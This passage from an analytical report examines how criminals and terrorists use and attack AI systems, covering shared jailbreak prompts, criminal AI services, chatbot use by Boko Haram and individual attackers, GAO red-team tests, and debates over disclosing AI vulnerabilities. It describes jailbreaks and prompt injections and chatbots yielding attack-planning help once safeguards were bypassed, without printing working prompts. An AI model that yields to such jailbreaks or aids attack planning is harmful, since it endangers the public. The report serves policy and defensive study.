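Ordinary users have shared jailbreaks since shortly after ChatGPT's release. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped the prompts into 131 communities and found 28 accounts that had kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Over time, sharing moved from discussion forums to websites that collect prompts.

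In the researchers' tests, five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. In 2023, then, a public jailbreak could keep working for months, whereas the few attempts that Google recorded in 2024 all failed. Better safeguards may explain the difference, but the two groups of prompts aren't comparable. Shen and colleagues chose the most effective prompts from a large collection, while the hackers seem to have pasted in whatever they found.

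The study shows that jailbreaks were easy to find, but not that criminals used them. Many people who share jailbreaks are curious, bored or annoyed by refusals. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence of criminal use. It examined 212 services and projects that offered language models for malicious purposes, identified eight models behind them and recovered 182 prompts for getting round the safeguards of commercial models. Some operators used such prompts, and others used models without safeguards.

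Both studies are dated, because models and safeguards have changed greatly since the researchers collected their data. The business model has lasted, though. In 2025 criminals advertised a service called Xanthorox as a custom AI for generating malware and phishing messages, but Google says in its February 2026 report that the service relied on jailbroken commercial models. They included Gemini, joined to several open-source programs, according to @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026), a Japanese news report. Customers of such a service don't have to find a jailbreak or know that the service uses one. The accounts don't identify the source of the operators' jailbreaks, so Xanthorox is evidence of a trade in jailbreaking but not that criminals took up jailbreaks from research.

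Sellers on criminal forums now offer a range of AI products. Google followed advertisements on English- and Russian-language forums during 2025 and concluded that the market had matured. Sellers copied the marketing of legitimate software, with free versions that carried advertising and subscriptions for extra features. They claimed that almost every notable tool could help with phishing. Some offered fake images to pass identity checks at banks and other companies. Using these images may, in some cases, be an attack on an AI system. Most of the other products were for carrying out attacks with AI.

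Advertisements for criminal AI tools are evidence only of what people hope to sell. Sophos, a security company, described AI tools on English-language criminal marketplaces in 2026 but had not tested the sellers' claims. Several of the tools were open source, and the people posting them encouraged other members to find malicious uses for legitimate AI. One seller's website displayed praise from users, which the seller could easily have invented.

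Prices are somewhat better evidence of what criminals want. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which summarises another of Google's reports, reports that marketplace prices for hijacked AI access more than doubled in 2026. Thieves also look for files that contain keys to paid AI services. Rising prices could mean that more criminals want access or that providers are closing stolen accounts faster. Either way, criminals are paying for access to the models, and Storm-2139's business depended on the same kind of access.

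### Why uptake has been limited

For jailbreaks, the best explanation is probably that easier methods are available. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer can lie about why they want it, pay for a service such as Xanthorox, or download a model without safeguards. Visitors to the Ollure decoy asked for such models far more often than for forbidden content. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that spammers prefer the cheapest method that works, and this seems to apply here too.

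That explanation applies less to prompts for stealing data, because a criminal can't download a model that contains a company's email. Reliability may matter more for these attacks. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before the researchers published it, so a criminal who copied the published attack would have failed. If researchers generally wait for a fix, a lack of uptake is partly a success for coordinated disclosure and not a sign that criminals ignore research. A prompt written for one assistant may also fail on another, and the criminal has no easy way to test it on the victim's system.

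Google attributes the lack of uptake to attackers seeing indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and to AI systems often failing to carry out the harmful action reliably even when they followed the planted instruction. Google expects both obstacles to shrink, because newer systems are more capable and therefore more valuable targets, and because attackers can use AI agents to do more of the work. This is plausible, since the attack on Cline was worthwhile only because Cline's agent could run commands.

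Lack of skill is a weaker explanation than it used to be. Few criminals could have rebuilt the road-sign attacks from the published papers, as Wang and colleagues did, but a language model can now do some of that work. Google says in its February report that a Chinese group repeatedly gave Gemini the documentation for open-source tools and asked how to use them. By May, according to Google, a group called APT45 was sending thousands of prompts to analyse known software flaws and check published exploit code. A group could ask for the same help with a paper about attacking an AI system, although neither report describes one doing so.

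The Anthropic data also suggest that skill is a weaker barrier in AI-assisted hacking. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score and found a weak correlation (0.28) between the user's technical skill and the rest of the score. However, the score measures how concerning the activity was, not whether an attack succeeded, and the sample includes only people Anthropic caught. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a novice can now do whatever an expert can.

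All of these explanations could be premature, because attackers may just need a year or two to adopt published attacks, as they do with many software flaws. If so, the prompts published in 2025 should begin to appear in attacks in 2026 and 2027. If fixes are the main reason criminals haven't used them, most of those prompts will never appear, but attacks on weaknesses that developers can't repair should spread. Google could help to distinguish between these two explanations by repeating its search for the same published prompts each year, preferably in email as well as on the web.

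Criminals may also have adopted more published attacks than anyone has noticed. A company that loses data through its AI assistant may know only that the data is gone. Even Cline, in its own account, doesn't identify the planted instruction that probably started its break-in.

### From users and criminals to researchers

Researchers and developers also learn from attackers. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that ordinary users had invented, and Lin and colleagues recovered prompts from malicious services. Phishers were blurring logos and advertisers were distorting pornographic images before researchers collected and classified these tricks. After the Chinese group's pretext worked on Gemini, Google used the exchange to strengthen the model and the filters around it.

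Uptake is hard to trace because an attack may circulate before a paper describes it. Suppose a paper describes a jailbreak in March and police find the same prompt on a criminal's computer in June. The criminal may have read the paper, or the criminal and the researchers may both have taken the prompt from a forum where somebody posted it in January. An investigator would need the date of the earliest known use as well as the date of the paper.

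A paper about a method taken from a public forum gives attackers less new information than an original discovery would, but it can still do some harm. Someone looking for a jailbreak in 2023 had more than a thousand public prompts to choose from, many of which presumably didn't work. A paper that named the five most effective would have saved that person a lot of trial and error, at least until developers used the same list to block those prompts.

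## Does publicity make terrorist use more likely?

Publicity about a type of weapon has led at least one terrorist group to take an interest in it, according to a memo by one of the group's leaders. Nobody has documented the same effect for attacks on AI. There is no well-documented public case of terrorists poisoning, hijacking or stealing a deployed AI system. Some have jailbroken chatbots, which counts as an attack in this report, and several people planning violence have simply asked a chatbot questions.

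### The al-Qaeda memo

The memo is the best-known example of an attention hazard, in which publicity points attackers to an idea they had overlooked. It became public by luck, after Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, needed to replace a smashed laptop in late 2001. ArtsJournal (2004) recounts that he paid $1,100 for two computers stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, had been the main user of one. Cullison described what he found in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

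Al-Zawahiri wrote the memo on 15 April 1999 to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander. He wrote that the enemy had begun thinking about chemical and biological weapons before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda became aware of them only because the enemy kept voicing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

He probably meant that the warnings made the weapons seem attainable to a group that had thought of them as something for states. Some people in al-Qaeda must already have heard of such weapons, because Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had carried out a notorious chemical attack in Tokyo four years earlier.

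Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s, and it may have developed some workable chemical devices. But as far as anyone knows, it has never shown a serious ability to use chemical or biological weapons in an attack. If the warnings did prompt part of that research, they led to more attempts but no known success.

Al-Zawahiri's memo is good evidence that an attention hazard can affect a terrorist group, because he was writing privately to a colleague. It is weaker evidence of how much the warnings mattered. The colleague was a commander whose support he would have needed, and "our enemies are afraid of this" is a persuasive argument for a new weapon, so he may have exaggerated how much the warnings influenced him. The memo also can't show how long al-Qaeda would have taken to become interested without them.

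A single memo can't show how often warnings attract terrorists' interest, either, because people rarely record the warnings they ignore. In the case of cyberterrorism, years of publicity about an idea that terrorist groups already had did not lead to the attack that people feared. In 2009 President Obama said that al-Qaeda and other groups had spoken of wanting to launch a cyberattack on the United States, and such warnings have been common since. Yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

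### How terrorist groups choose their methods

Terrorists usually prefer methods that are cheap, familiar and reliable. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed in 2007 that attackers look for means that are, among other things, easy to obtain, simple and safe for the user. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin later drew up a similar list, adding that the technology should be mature and on general sale. Nobody has properly tested either list, but recent attacks in Europe fit both.

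Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in the EU in 2025. Most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, and nine of those 12 used the same kind of weapon, one that takes no technical knowledge to use.

Attackers also need more than knowledge. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism, but materials and organisation remain obstacles. Some groups don't want to cause a catastrophe. A group that depends on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy risks losing all three if it kills indiscriminately.

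New methods spread partly through imitation. An attack that someone has already carried out is better evidence that a method works than any official warning. Groups also advertise methods to their followers. Europol thinks that wider access to materials and technical guidance has made would-be attackers more willing to explore new methods, especially when propaganda promotes them.

Aum Shinrikyo is the most famous exception to terrorists' preference for familiar means. Most terrorist innovation is much more modest and uses products already on sale. The Provisional IRA, for example, adapted a cheap gadget made for motorists.

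Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers in the nineteenth century to television in the twentieth. Broekaret and Clarke, in an essay on Islamic State's use of technology, describe how extremists built recruitment networks on social media before the platforms had teams to remove them. They also warn against assuming that each new technology will bring mass radicalisation or a new kind of violence, since that assumption has often been wrong.

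Given this evidence, terrorists seem likely to use chatbots, which are cheap, easy to use and available almost everywhere, but unlikely to compute adversarial examples. If spammers find this too much trouble, a lone attacker with a simple weapon has even less reason to try it.

### Have terrorists attacked AI systems?

None of the 17 clearly labelled incidents in MITRE's catalogue involves a known terrorist group. The closest thing to an evasion attack is supporters of terrorist groups getting propaganda past moderators. Europol reports that they regularly edit official propaganda to spread it more widely, and sometimes prefer material made by ordinary users because it is harder to detect and remove. If a classifier is used to detect the material, this could be crude evasion like that used by advertisers on Chinese platforms. But Europol doesn't distinguish material that got past software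 from material that human moderators missed.

Jailbreaks are better documented. According to Europol, most AI tools refuse to create illegal content, so much of the AI-generated propaganda is hateful but legal. Some users jailbroke the tools to get round the refusals, and users recorded and shared jailbreak methods. Europol describes these cases in general terms and doesn't say how many there were.

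The absence of other reported attacks on AI systems is stronger evidence that terrorists haven't carried them out than that fraudsters haven't. A fraudster who fools an identity check wants nobody to notice, but a terrorist attack is meant to frighten people, so a group that had made an AI system cause visible harm would usually want the credit. This reasoning doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because a terrorist preparing an attack would want to keep a useful conversation with a chatbot secret.

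### Chatbots in Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence of jailbreaking by a terrorist group comes from a study of Boko Haram published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. They told her that both main factions had used AI to help with weapons, planning and security, and to review operations afterwards.

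Juelich told the news agency AFP that the groups had dedicated AI units and training in how to use chatbots, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* adds that the trainers, who reportedly had links to Islamic State, taught members to open accounts, phrase questions and get round safety restrictions. ADF Magazine, a military magazine about Africa, quotes Juelich's conclusion that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

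If the former members' accounts are right, these jailbreaks were successful real-world attacks on AI systems. But interviews can't show exactly what the chatbots answered or whether the answers were correct. Former fighters may misremember, exaggerate, or credit the chatbots with something their comrades already knew. Settling the matter would require the groups' chat records or an examination of equipment they had changed on a chatbot's advice.

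The evidence is also older than the study's publication date suggests. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mainly to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, whereas NDTV says Juelich conducted them over the past year. On either account, the former members were describing models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may refuse more of these requests, but they can give more capable help when they comply.

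Juelich's findings conflict with what many specialists believed. In *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat* (March 2024), Wells judged that terrorists' experiments with generative AI had been relatively limited and that its most obvious benefits to them were in propaganda. That was a reasonable reading of the public evidence, but if Boko Haram was already training its members by then, the evidence lagged well behind what the group was doing. It could also lag behind what other groups are doing today.

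Nothing in these reports suggests that Boko Haram turned to chatbots because of Western warnings. Its members learned from trainers who visited them, so the idea spread through an existing alliance. It is not known where the trainers got their jailbreaks. They may have found them on public websites, as did the state-backed hackers who tried jailbreaks on Gemini.

### Individual attackers and suspects

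Police and courts have described several people who consulted chatbots before an attack or while allegedly planning one. Not all of them were terrorists in the legal sense.

| Case | Reported use of a chatbot | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 2024 | Background research for a possible attack | Guilty plea and sentencing remarks |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions about materials and the law | Police; the attacker died |
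| Somalia, early 2025 | Help with joining Islamic State | Prosecution; the defendant denied the charges |
| Florida, April 2025 | Advice on preparing an attack | Allegation by the state's attorney general |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Drafting a manifesto and preparing an attack | Researchers' summary |
| Paris, May 2026 | Help with planning an attack | Allegation by investigators |
| Győr, Hungary, September 2026 | Discussing an attack and preparations for it | Police; the investigation was still open |

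The Las Vegas case received the most publicity. Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, killed himself just before an explosion he had planned with some help from ChatGPT. The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on American soil of somebody using ChatGPT in this way. OpenAI replied that its systems provide publicly available information and warn users against harmful activity, according to The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect's Use of ChatGPT*. The police account gives this reply some support, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in making it. LB.ua's *Підозрюваний у теракті біля готелю Трампа використовував для підготовки атаки ChatGPT* (2025), a Ukrainian news report, reports that Livelsberger apparently used the chatbot as a search engine and could have found the same information elsewhere.

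The Sydney case has the strongest evidence, because a judge examined it. Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* reports that the boy, who had just turned 14, asked ChatGPT about a convicted terrorist, about prisons and about security at possible targets. He found his technical instructions on the messaging service Telegram and watched related videos on YouTube, so the most dangerous material would have been available to him even if ChatGPT had refused every question. The judge found that he had no concrete plans and had obtained no materials, and gave him a community sentence.

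In other cases it is hard to tell what the chatbot contributed. Axadle's *Man accused of using AI chatbot to seek Islamic State contacts* covers the August 2026 trial of Mohamed Mohamoud, who denied preparing acts of terrorism. Prosecutors said he travelled to Somalia, couldn't find anyone to get him into Islamic State, and asked a chatbot for help. They said he was later in touch with two recruiters, but it isn't clear whether the chatbot played any part in this.

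The Florida allegation is more serious. The Insider's *Чат-боты OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI и Google выдали аудиторам Конгресса США сведения* reports that the state's attorney general opened a criminal case against OpenAI in April 2026 over a university attack that killed two people. He says ChatGPT advised the attacker on his preparations. No court has tested that claim yet.

The Finnish attacker was 16, according to GNET, an academic network that studies extremism and technology. He used AI to draft a manifesto, and attackers, like other people, use chatbots for ordinary writing. As chatbots become more common, investigators will find chatbot use in more attackers' histories, even if it makes no difference to the attacks. Investigators can also recover chat logs much more easily than they can reconstruct what an attacker said to a friend.

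Press reports can stretch the category further. MS NOW's *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror* discussed the Las Vegas case alongside an attack in New Orleans on the same day. The New Orleans perpetrator had worn glasses with AI features, but owning such glasses is not evidence that AI helped him.

Using a chatbot can also expose a suspect to the police. In the Hungarian case, an American AI company noticed a user writing about violent attacks and told the FBI, which told the Hungarian police. They arrested a 16-year-old boy at home, according to 444.hu's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026). Using a search engine carries a similar risk. Europol describes two young men in Belgium who were detected in September 2025 because of their internet searches. But a chatbot's operator may be able to read a user's stated intentions as well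 as search terms.

### Whether a chatbot adds anything to a search engine

Tests have repeatedly shown that chatbots will give harmful answers, but the published tests of terrorist misuse haven't measured how much those answers add to what an ordinary search would find. In *Generating Terror*, Weimann, Pack and colleagues (2024) tried to get help from chatbots for imagined terrorists. According to the Jerusalem Post, they used commands meant to jailbreak the models. The jailbreaks often worked, but asking directly worked almost as often, which means many of the safeguards were hardly an obstacle. Developers have long since replaced those models.

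Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, tested 27 newer models with single questions, without long attempts at persuasion. It judged that about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help. Open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request, so keeping jailbreaks secret would not stop anyone who uses such a model.

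The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, ran the closest thing to a realistic trial. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that each chatbot at first applied some safeguards, such as refusing requests or removing information. The investigators got past these and obtained usable information from all four in less than 12 hours of testing each. They checked the resulting plans as far as they safely could, partly by consulting experts, and called them largely viable.

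This is a demonstrated attack, since the investigators were testers. They also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the chatbots didn't produce the plans alone. Some of the chatbots' answers were wrong. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps and a date on which the expected event wasn't taking place. A teenager might miss mistakes that a trained investigator could catch before they mattered.

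Anthropic asked whether the tests showed any advantage over internet searches. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Anthropic's objection is good, even though the company benefits from it. To answer it, researchers would have to give two similar groups the same harmless stand-in task, let only one group use a chatbot, and compare the quality of the results and the time taken.

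OpenAI later gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 of the responses the GAO reviewed. The company says that the new model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. But OpenAI ran the test itself and repeated old requests, whereas someone who was refused could reword the request or try another chatbot. Daniel Byman, a terrorism expert at Georgetown University, says that terrorist groups already switch between several chatbots.

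A chatbot can plausibly do some things that a search engine can't, such as combining scattered facts into a plan and answering follow-up questions about a particular problem. It can also take spoken questions, as a former commander told Juelich, which might matter a good deal to fighters who read poorly. It can serve as a companion too. Before his arrest in 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail discussed his plan to kill with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. A British court later convicted him of treason, but it is hard to know whether he would have acted without the chatbot.

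The public record shows more clearly that chatbots were convenient for individuals such as Livelsberger and the boy in Sydney than that they gave them new capabilities. Boko Haram is more likely to have gained capability, because its members reportedly received training and used chatbots repeatedly on practical problems. European figures show no obvious surge in violence. The number of completed, failed and foiled attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, although arrests for terrorist offences rose from 449 to 486. A modest effect of chatbots in either direction would not be visible in numbers this small, given the many other influences on terrorism.

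### What publicity could still change

The GAO withheld its prompts, its methods and the names of the chatbots behind each plan for safety reasons, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. But publicity about the report spread the general idea that chatbots can produce such plans. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the investigation, said a terrorist could get a concrete plan for a deadly attack from an AI platform in less than 12 hours. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has compared terrorists' plans for AI to "digital nuclear weapons". These statements resemble the warnings that al-Zawahiri's memo describes, in which enemies kept saying how easily someone could do something terrible.

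Publicity probably has a smaller effect with AI than it had in 1999, when al-Qaeda was apparently learning that unfamiliar weapons might be within its reach. By late 2026 it was widely known that chatbots answer questions, and *Voice of Khorasan*, an English-language magazine of Islamic State's Khorasan branch, had already encouraged its readers to use AI tools. A headline might still persuade a hesitant person that the safeguards are weak, but a working jailbreak would help that person more.

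The memo is more relevant to attacks that terrorists don't yet seem to have considered, such as making an AI system cause physical harm. If officials repeatedly described such an attack as devastating and easy, they could make it seem attainable, as the warnings of the 1990s apparently did for chemical and biological weapons. Terrorists would still have to believe the attack was more reliable than the simple methods they already use, and attacks such as altering road signs have mostly failed against real products.

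Interviews like Juelich's could provide better evidence than another old memo. She has shown that former members will talk about how they used chatbots. Researchers could also ask where the trainers first got the idea, whether they had seen it in the news, and which warnings they read and ignored.

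## When should an attack on an AI system be published, and in how much detail?

The person who finds an attack should usually tell the developer first, and publish once a fix is in place or an agreed time has passed. How much to publish depends mainly on how well the fix works and whether it can reach every copy of the model. This advice can be hard to follow because more than a third of AI companies have no public channel for reports, and the two leading developers that pay for reports of the most dangerous jailbreaks also require the finder to keep them confidential.

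### Four choices

| Choice | What defenders get | What other researchers get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer only | The developer can prepare a fix, but customers and competitors learn nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the report leaks |
| Publish the finding without the means | Customers can limit what the system is allowed to do | A problem to study, but no way to check the claim | The idea, and some reason to think it works |
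| Publish in full after a delay | Time to prepare a fix, then the details needed to test it | The method, some months late | The method, possibly after a fix |
| Publish in full at once | The details, with no fix ready | The method immediately | A method that works until somebody fixes the flaw |

Coordinated disclosure normally means the third choice, but a finder can also combine the choices, for example by giving the developer the complete method and the public a summary. A summary is often enough for customers, who can restrict an assistant without knowing the wording of the attack.

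Some evidence should never appear in public. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *FLARE-AI* that when a flaw makes a model generate child sexual abuse material, even possessing the proof may be illegal. But some people would use a published attack for a good reason. Tuovinen and Halunen mention people who exploit weaknesses to protect their privacy from mass surveillance, so a paper on evading face recognition could help a peaceful protester as well as a burglar.

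### What vendors' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from Gartner product lists and looked for policies on company websites, on bug-bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16% had a disclosure programme that accepts reports without paying. The remaining 8% offered little more than an email address.

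Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses at all. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded particular kinds.

| Kind of weakness | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
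| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |

These numbers are small. Only 11 of the 264 companies took a position on jailbreaking, the attack that companies most often exclude. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix flaws in its AI products. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and has such a policy, has fixed a prompt-injection flaw. Piao and colleagues read public documents up to August 2025, so they couldn't see the terms of private programmes, and some companies will have changed their policies since.

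The most common reasons for excluding an AI weakness were that it had no demonstrable effect on security (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Google's policy says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Excluding jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session makes sense if the concern is protecting one customer from another, but not if the user wants help to hurt somebody outside the conversation. Even if complete prevention is infeasible, reports can still be useful because a partial fix can stop many attempts.

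Companies have a good reason to avoid a flood of reports about single bad answers. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that everyone expects machine-learning models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is hardly worth reading, but one describing an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. A company could apply the same test to jailbreaks, accepting reports of repeatable methods and rejecting reports of single bad answers.

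### Bounties, silence and legal protection

Bug bounties give people a reason to report a finding to the developer instead of selling it or posting it online. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public information about rewards for AI weaknesses. Of these, 20 paid the same rates as for ordinary software flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

Stricter terms apply to the most dangerous jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an August 2026 opinion article (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), describes the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has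 fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that prompts and harmful answers should stay confidential, but want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed.

Anthropic has shown that looser terms are possible. Its programme for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement. Participants may publish after agreeing the timing and may tell other companies about the jailbreak. Anthropic introduced the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the looser terms better than the severity of the risk does.

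They also say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. That is one person's experience, and both men do the kind of testing they want companies to reward. Their claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report is a little too strong, because Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives an email address for jailbreaks.

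It is less clear whether the law protects someone who uses that address. Many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI weaknesses, compared with 18% of the others. Anthropic's promise covers research that follows its policy. That policy invites reports of jailbreaks but excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic also decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its promise can't prevent a prosecution or a lawsuit by another company.

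A bounty for finding ways around an AI system's safeguards is only useful if somebody deals with the reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have said that such bounties could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warned that companies without sound processes might mishandle reports, according to Professional Security.

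Private reporting can work quickly when the developer is ready for it. US government testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Jailbreaks may take longer to fix, because this attack relied partly on conventional software flaws. The testers also had a working relationship with OpenAI that most independent researchers lack.

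### Why one flaw may need many reports

A flaw in one company's model may also affect its competitors' models. Universal jailbreaks get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls them coordination problems rather than "single-vendor bugs". If the finder tells only one company, that company can protect its users, but its competitors' users remain exposed. Publishing after the first company's fix would then give attackers a method that still works against the other models.

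If a travel company's chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI or Google, the travel company can limit what the chatbot does but can't retrain the model. The finder may not know which model the chatbot uses. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) noted that no list showed which products used which algorithms. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either forward reports to the model's developer or say whose model they use, so that the finder can report the attack to the developer directly.

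At present, the person who finds an attack does most of the reporting to affected organisations. Anthropic's policy asks people to send a separate report to each one. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers saw little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an agreement to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders don't know how much the companies use it.

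FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts, lets someone who finds a flaw report it to several developers, security agencies and databases with one form. The form requires only six answers. It accepts every kind of flaw, a principle from a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, so the finder doesn't have to decide first whether a jailbreak is a "vulnerability". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement, in which companies and agencies subscribe to reports about particular models or risks.

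Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their system reduces that risk by not storing reports by default, but each recipient still has a copy. The finder must also decide whether to wait for the slowest recipient before publishing. If four of five companies have installed a fix, publishing the method exposes the fifth company's users to attack, while waiting indefinitely lets that company block publication.

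### Two decisions to publish

In July 2023 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published an automated method of jailbreaking language models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues later called it the first such method. It worked on commercial chatbots as well as models that anyone could download. Fast Company reported that the researchers had told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing. The companies had time to block the exact attacks the researchers published, but not attacks of that type in general. One of the researchers, Zico Kolter, said that the team had thousands more.

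The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* said the finding mattered because researchers urgently needed to work on defences, and because decision-makers should not assume that anyone could reliably protect AI systems from attacks by users. The need for defences is a reason to publish the method, since people designing a defence need something to test it against. But a credible announcement without the method would have been enough to warn decision-makers.

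The publication attracted researchers. In an account on the website of Gray Swan, an AI security company, Zou and colleagues describe a "gold rush" of work on both jailbreaking and defence. Attackers could therefore also benefit from some of the later research. No comparison shows how quickly attacks or defences would have progressed if the team had kept the method private.

In April 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak that its own researchers had found. It worked on Anthropic's models and on those of other companies. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company had already briefed competitors and academics in confidence and put some defences in place. It gave four reasons for publishing:

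- Other researchers could help to find a fix sooner.
- Anthropic wanted AI companies and researchers to get into the habit of sharing such findings.
- The attack was simple and related to published work, so somebody else would probably discover it soon.
- Current models did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks", so it was better to work on the problem before more dangerous models arrived.

The second reason supports the confidential briefing more than publication, because companies can share findings without telling the public. The third reason is stronger if the prediction was right, because keeping the attack secret for a few more weeks would have achieved little once competitors had been able to respond.

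The fourth reason is the most dated, because it was about the models of 2024 and Anthropic now treats some jailbreaks as much more serious. In 2026 it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks, whose top level is "critical". Anyone who cites the 2024 decision as a precedent should therefore check whether this reason still applies to the model in question.

Both teams told developers before publishing, and both published before anyone had a complete fix. The university researchers could warn companies but couldn't change the commercial models themselves. Anthropic ran one of the affected services, so it could test defences on it. One defence reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case, while training the model to refuse only delayed the attack.

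### Openness and restraint

Supporters of openness argue that defenders can't fix what they don't know about. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google looks for newly disclosed attacks on social media, blogs and elsewhere, reproduces them, and generates variants to train and test its defences. Publication can therefore help a company that the researcher never contacted. Private sharing could do the same without informing attackers when the finder knows every affected company and each has somewhere to receive a report, but many companies don't.

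Publication also puts pressure on slow companies. Cline, for example, acted on Khan's private report only after he published his findings. Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and others told several companies about a weakness in their language software and received little response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering reports, since a written record could later help to show negligence. Setting a deadline addresses much of this problem without immediate publication, but the company has to believe that the researcher will publish when the deadline passes, and a promise of indefinite silence removes that pressure altogether.

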